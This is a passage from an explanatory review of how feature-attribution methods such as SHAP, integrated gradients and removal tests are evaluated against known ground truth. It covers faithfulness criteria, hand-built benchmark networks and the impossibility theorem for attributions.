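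Koenen and Wright trained a neural network on 2,000 rows of these data, and the methods' scores followed this pattern. On real data about criminal defendants, they found that the methods' rankings disagreed widely. They argue that this comes mostly from how each method measures an effect, and much less from some methods being better than others. They also object to benchmarks that treat slopes as the truth for methods that divide up a prediction, which is how the furnace study tested SHAP.

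### Separating the method's error from the model's

Once the question is clear, one has to say whether it concerns the trained model or the function that generated the data. The trained model is always a known function, since anyone who has it can run it on any input. Its exact slopes and SHAP values can therefore be computed even with real data, given enough computing time. The generating function and the exact distribution of the inputs are known only with synthetic data.

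The full procedure has five steps. Suppose a learning method has fitted data from $f = x^2$ and returned $0.9x^2 + 0.1x$.

1. State the question. Here it is how far $x$ moves the prediction at $x = 1$ from the average.
2. State whether it concerns the generating function or the trained model.
3. Compute the exact answer for that function. It is $1 - 1 = 0$ for the generating function and $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for the trained model.
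4. Run the explanation software on the trained model and compare its answer with the exact one for the same model. With 100 background rows, the software's estimate of the average prediction is typically off by about 0.13, so it might return 0.23. The estimation error is then 0.13 and the model error is 0.10.
5. Score the result against the answer from step 3.

Using 10,000 background rows reduces the estimation error to about 0.013, but the model error stays at 0.10 until someone trains a better model.

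Skipping step 4 can make inaccurate software score better than exact software. If the random error had had the opposite sign, the software would have returned −0.03. That is closer to the generating function's 0 than the trained model's exact value is, so a benchmark that measured only the total error would rank the noisy estimate above the exact one.

### Choosing a score

Three kinds of score are common. Rank agreement measures only how well the order of the inputs matches their true order of importance. An error measure, such as the root-mean-square error, shows how far the attributions are from their true values. The third score is the share of attribution that goes to irrelevant inputs.

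They can favour different explanations. Start from the exact mean absolute SHAP values for Friedman's function, which include 1.28 for $x_3$ and 1.25 for $x_5$, and compare three explanations that are each wrong in one way:

| Explanation | Order of the inputs | Root-mean-square error | Share given to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the scores of $x_3$ and $x_5$ | One pair reversed | 0.013 | 0% |
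| Halves every score | Correct | 0.65 | 0% |
| Gives 0.18 to each irrelevant input | Correct | 0.13 | 9% |

The explanation with the smallest error is the only one with the inputs in the wrong order, because $x_3$ and $x_5$ are nearly tied. Rank agreement is a reasonable choice if the user will pick the top few inputs for further study, though it shouldn't penalise swaps between near-ties. The size of the error matters most if someone will act on the numbers themselves, such as an engineer who uses the slope to adjust a furnace setting.

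As with the overfitted model of Friedman's function, credit for irrelevant inputs counts as an error only if the question concerns the generating function.

To interpret any faithfulness score, one needs to know what an uninformative explanation would get. Random ranks reached a cosine similarity of about 0.85 on the physics equations, so a score of 0.9 there would be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

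### Tests with a built-in winner

Many evaluations use a test that needs only the model instead of comparing explanations with the exact answer. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of the papers that called an application explainable did not evaluate the explanations quantitatively at all.

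One such test checks whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. SHAP always passes because Shapley's rule guarantees the sum, a property that Sarpong and Commey describe as a theorem about the method, true for any model or data. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the credit went to the right inputs. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -2$, the SHAP values add up to −0.5. An explanation that gives −0.5 to an irrelevant $x_3$ and nothing to the other inputs also passes, while the correct slopes, 3, 1 and 0, fail.

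Checking that SHAP values have the right sum isn't much use for finding sampling errors, because Kernel SHAP forces its estimates to have that sum however few subsets it samples.

Removal tests look more demanding. They replace the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and measure how quickly the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Consider $3x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1, 5)$:

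- Replacing an input by zero changes the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so an explanation does best if it ranks $x_2$ first, as slope times input does.
- Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so ranking by slope does best.
- If the averages are 0 and 5, replacing an input by its average changes the output by 3 and 0. Ranking by SHAP does best.

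Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove the first two results for linear models in general. When inputs are replaced with zeros, the best methods include slope times input and integrated gradients. When noise is added, the best methods are the plain and smoothed slopes. They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the choice of replacement.

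The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, gave a more stable ranking, but about 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues found that the existing replacements that removed more information also produced less realistic images. They propose computing a replacement image for each model that leaves the model's last layer before the output close to zero. This improves the trade-off for images, but an input such as temperature has no obvious equivalent.

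Removal tests are also somewhat circular, because removing an input and measuring the loss in performance is already a definition of importance. Permutation importance removes inputs by shuffling, so it would have an advantage in any test that does the same. Haufe and colleagues add that removing a suppressor lowers a model's accuracy, so a method that assigns importance to a suppressor will score well on the test.

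### When faithfulness criteria disagree

One might hope that the disagreements would go away if everyone used careful criteria on a fully known function. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove otherwise with a small example. The function has four on/off inputs, all of them on, and its output is 20. Switching off any one input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared three explanations using three published criteria:

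- Infidelity, here the average squared difference between each attribution and the fall in output when one switches that input off. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency, the fall in output when one keeps only the two inputs with the highest attributions. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, the fall in output when one switches off those two inputs. Higher is better.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
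|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation gives every single-input effect exactly, but its top two inputs produce an output of only 1 on their own. The function isn't unusual in any obvious way, since switching an input on never lowers the output.

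Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common three-part form: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which alternative inputs to test the claim on, and how to combine the results into one number. They argue that the word "faithful" does not specify these parts, so each criterion completes the same requirement differently, and that one has to justify the choice of criterion by how the explanation will be used.

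Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to a rejected applicant, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley's rule, comparing the applicant with one the lender would approve. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the predicted risk (on a logarithmic scale), but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the heavy use alone would lower the predicted risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

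Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Fixing one would then change nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing applicants with someone near the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

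Their analysis assumes that higher outputs support the decision being explained. To use sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a regression model that predicts, say, a temperature, one would have to decide whether a rise or a fall in the output counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity doesn't require this choice, because it compares the changes in output that the explanation predicts with the actual changes.

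### Models built by hand

A method may score badly on a trained network because the network did not learn the generating function. *XAI-Units* avoids this problem by using neural networks with hand-set weights that compute the generating function exactly. The benchmark has seven generators of tabular data, each designed to test one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a cancellation.

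The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for three of the hand-built models. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP are two ways of estimating the same Shapley values. Absent inputs are set to zero throughout.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Shapley value sampling | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
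| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |

In the interaction model, a switch $c$ changes the weight of a continuous input $x$. If the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$, the output at $x = 2$ and $c = 1$ is 6. The benchmark's rule for the truth sets $x$ to zero first and $c$ second, which gives 6 to $x$ and 0 to $c$. Shapley's rule averages over both orders, which gives 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$. The benchmark therefore counts an exact Shapley value as an error here, and at least part of the 0.073 comes from how it defines the truth.

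The perfect score of integrated gradients also calls for some caution, because between the baseline and the case the method uses the network's output at values of $c$ between 0 and 1, which never occur. Another network that computed $(1 + 2c)x$ would give the same predictions for every real case, but integrated gradients would assign 4 and 2, as Shapley's rule does.

The cancellation model has a continuous input and a switch that cancels the input's effect. If the input would add 5 and the switch cancels it, the output is 0. The benchmark's true attributions are 5 for the input and −5 for the switch, while Shapley's rule gives 2.5 and −2.5, and integrated gradients gives 0 and 0. All three pass the sum test because each pair adds up to 0.

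The two Shapley columns should agree if both routines estimate their target well. They don't, so most of Kernel SHAP's extra error must be estimation error. *XAI-Units* attributes Kernel SHAP's poor scores to its use of a linear approximation for nonlinear models, but when fitted to all subsets, that approximation returns exact Shapley values for any model. More likely, Kernel SHAP sampled too few subsets.

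The benchmark also revealed a fault in a popular library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through a network. The library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. On a classification model, DeepLIFT's error was 62.9 with the default settings and 0 after the correction.

Hand-built networks may behave differently from trained ones. When the researchers trained networks on the same data, the error of integrated gradients on the interaction rose from 0 to 0.084, as expected from imperfect models, but its error on the cancellation fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes vanish.

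### The impossibility theorem

The slope and the SHAP value of $x^2$ at $x = 1$ show that a SHAP value can mislead about small changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how general the problem is. They ask whether the attributions for one case are enough to tell how the model behaves near that case, for instance whether raising an input raises the output.

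The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Two conditions must also hold: some of the background must lie outside the interval around the input's value that the question is about, and the class of possible models must include, for any behaviour inside the interval, functions that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

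Under these conditions, let the user choose any rule for deciding between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attributions. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's probabilities of being right about each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all models that show it. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 1, so no rule beats guessing.

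The reason is that a complete method depends on the average output over the background, and one can change that average by altering the function far from the case. An example with one input, uniform between −1 and 1, makes this concrete. Compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + 3x & \text{if } x < 0,\\ 1 - x & \text{if } x \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both average 0 and equal 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, so both have a SHAP value of 0.5 there, even though $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling.

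#### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not apply to slopes because they are not complete. In the example the slopes are 1 and −1, which settles the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope always identifies the model's sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, because they are not a rich enough class.

The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can run the model. Computing $f(0.6) = 0.6$ and $g(0.6) = 0.4$ is enough to tell the two functions apart. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for checking whether an input matters at all near a case. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and one wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random evaluations, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability at least

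$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give 92%. For ten inputs that vary together, the same test needs about 20,000 evaluations.

SHAP values for several cases also contain more information than the theorem allows. At $x = 0.6$ they are 0.6 for $f$ and 0.4 for $g$, so a plot of SHAP values against $x$ would rise for one function and fall for the other.

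The inequality describes the worst case, which might be rare. To check whether it is, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of backgrounds, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, when $n = 2$ and the background has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the SHAP value is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

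They also trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets, and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and other local methods often did better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

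The theorem is about using SHAP values to answer a question about nearby changes. SHAP satisfies the theorem's two requirements, and its values are still correct as distances from the average. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Is there a single true explanation?

In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) argues that one prediction can have more than one true explanation, even when we know exactly how the model works. Her example is a model that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that contains "good" and "nice" therefore scores 0.7.

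Shapley's rule gives 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because "good" would have produced 0.6 without "nice". Other methods look for the smallest set of words that produces the same prediction alone, and return only "nice". Both answers are correct, but the Shapley values don't show whether the model needed both words, and the smallest set doesn't show that "good" could nearly have replaced "nice".

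Sometimes neither the smallest sufficient set nor the Shapley values explain a prediction adequately. Camburu describes a model that adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste. If a review calls the appearance amazing, the smell good and the taste bad, the last two cancel, so the smallest sufficient set covers only the appearance. The Shapley values include all three aspects, but the words "appearance", "smell" and "taste" get 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, although the model treats the three aspects alike. She leaves the choice of explanation to the user and suggests that the two kinds together may give a fuller picture.

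Haufe and colleagues are much less willing to start from the existing methods, because they think a method often defines the problem it solves, so that no answer could count as wrong. The same objection applies to the physics benchmark, which scored each method against that method's own result on the true equation.

Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what users need to know, then turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known truth. Improvements such as robustness would come last. They call for more than one formal definition of correctness, because users need to know different things. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model unduly depends on a protected attribute, a doctor whether a diagnosis rests on a confounded measurement, and a developer which inputs the model never uses.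 Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

Both sides accept several kinds of true explanation, but they differ on whether an exact answer about the model is enough. Camburu counts both the Shapley values and the smallest sufficient set as true because both describe the model correctly. Haufe and colleagues think that most purposes also require facts about the data, including how the inputs came to be related to the output. A loan applicant can learn from a correct slope how the model's score would change with a higher reported salary, but not whether a higher salary would make repayment more likely.

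On $x^2$ with synthetic data this difference disappears, because the experimenter computed the output from the input and can answer both questions from the generating function. With real data, it may be impossible to answer the causal question from the model and the data alone. Haufe and colleagues also caution that a benchmark with a known truth can show that a method fails but can only partially validate it, since no set of synthetic examples covers every situation in which people will use the method.
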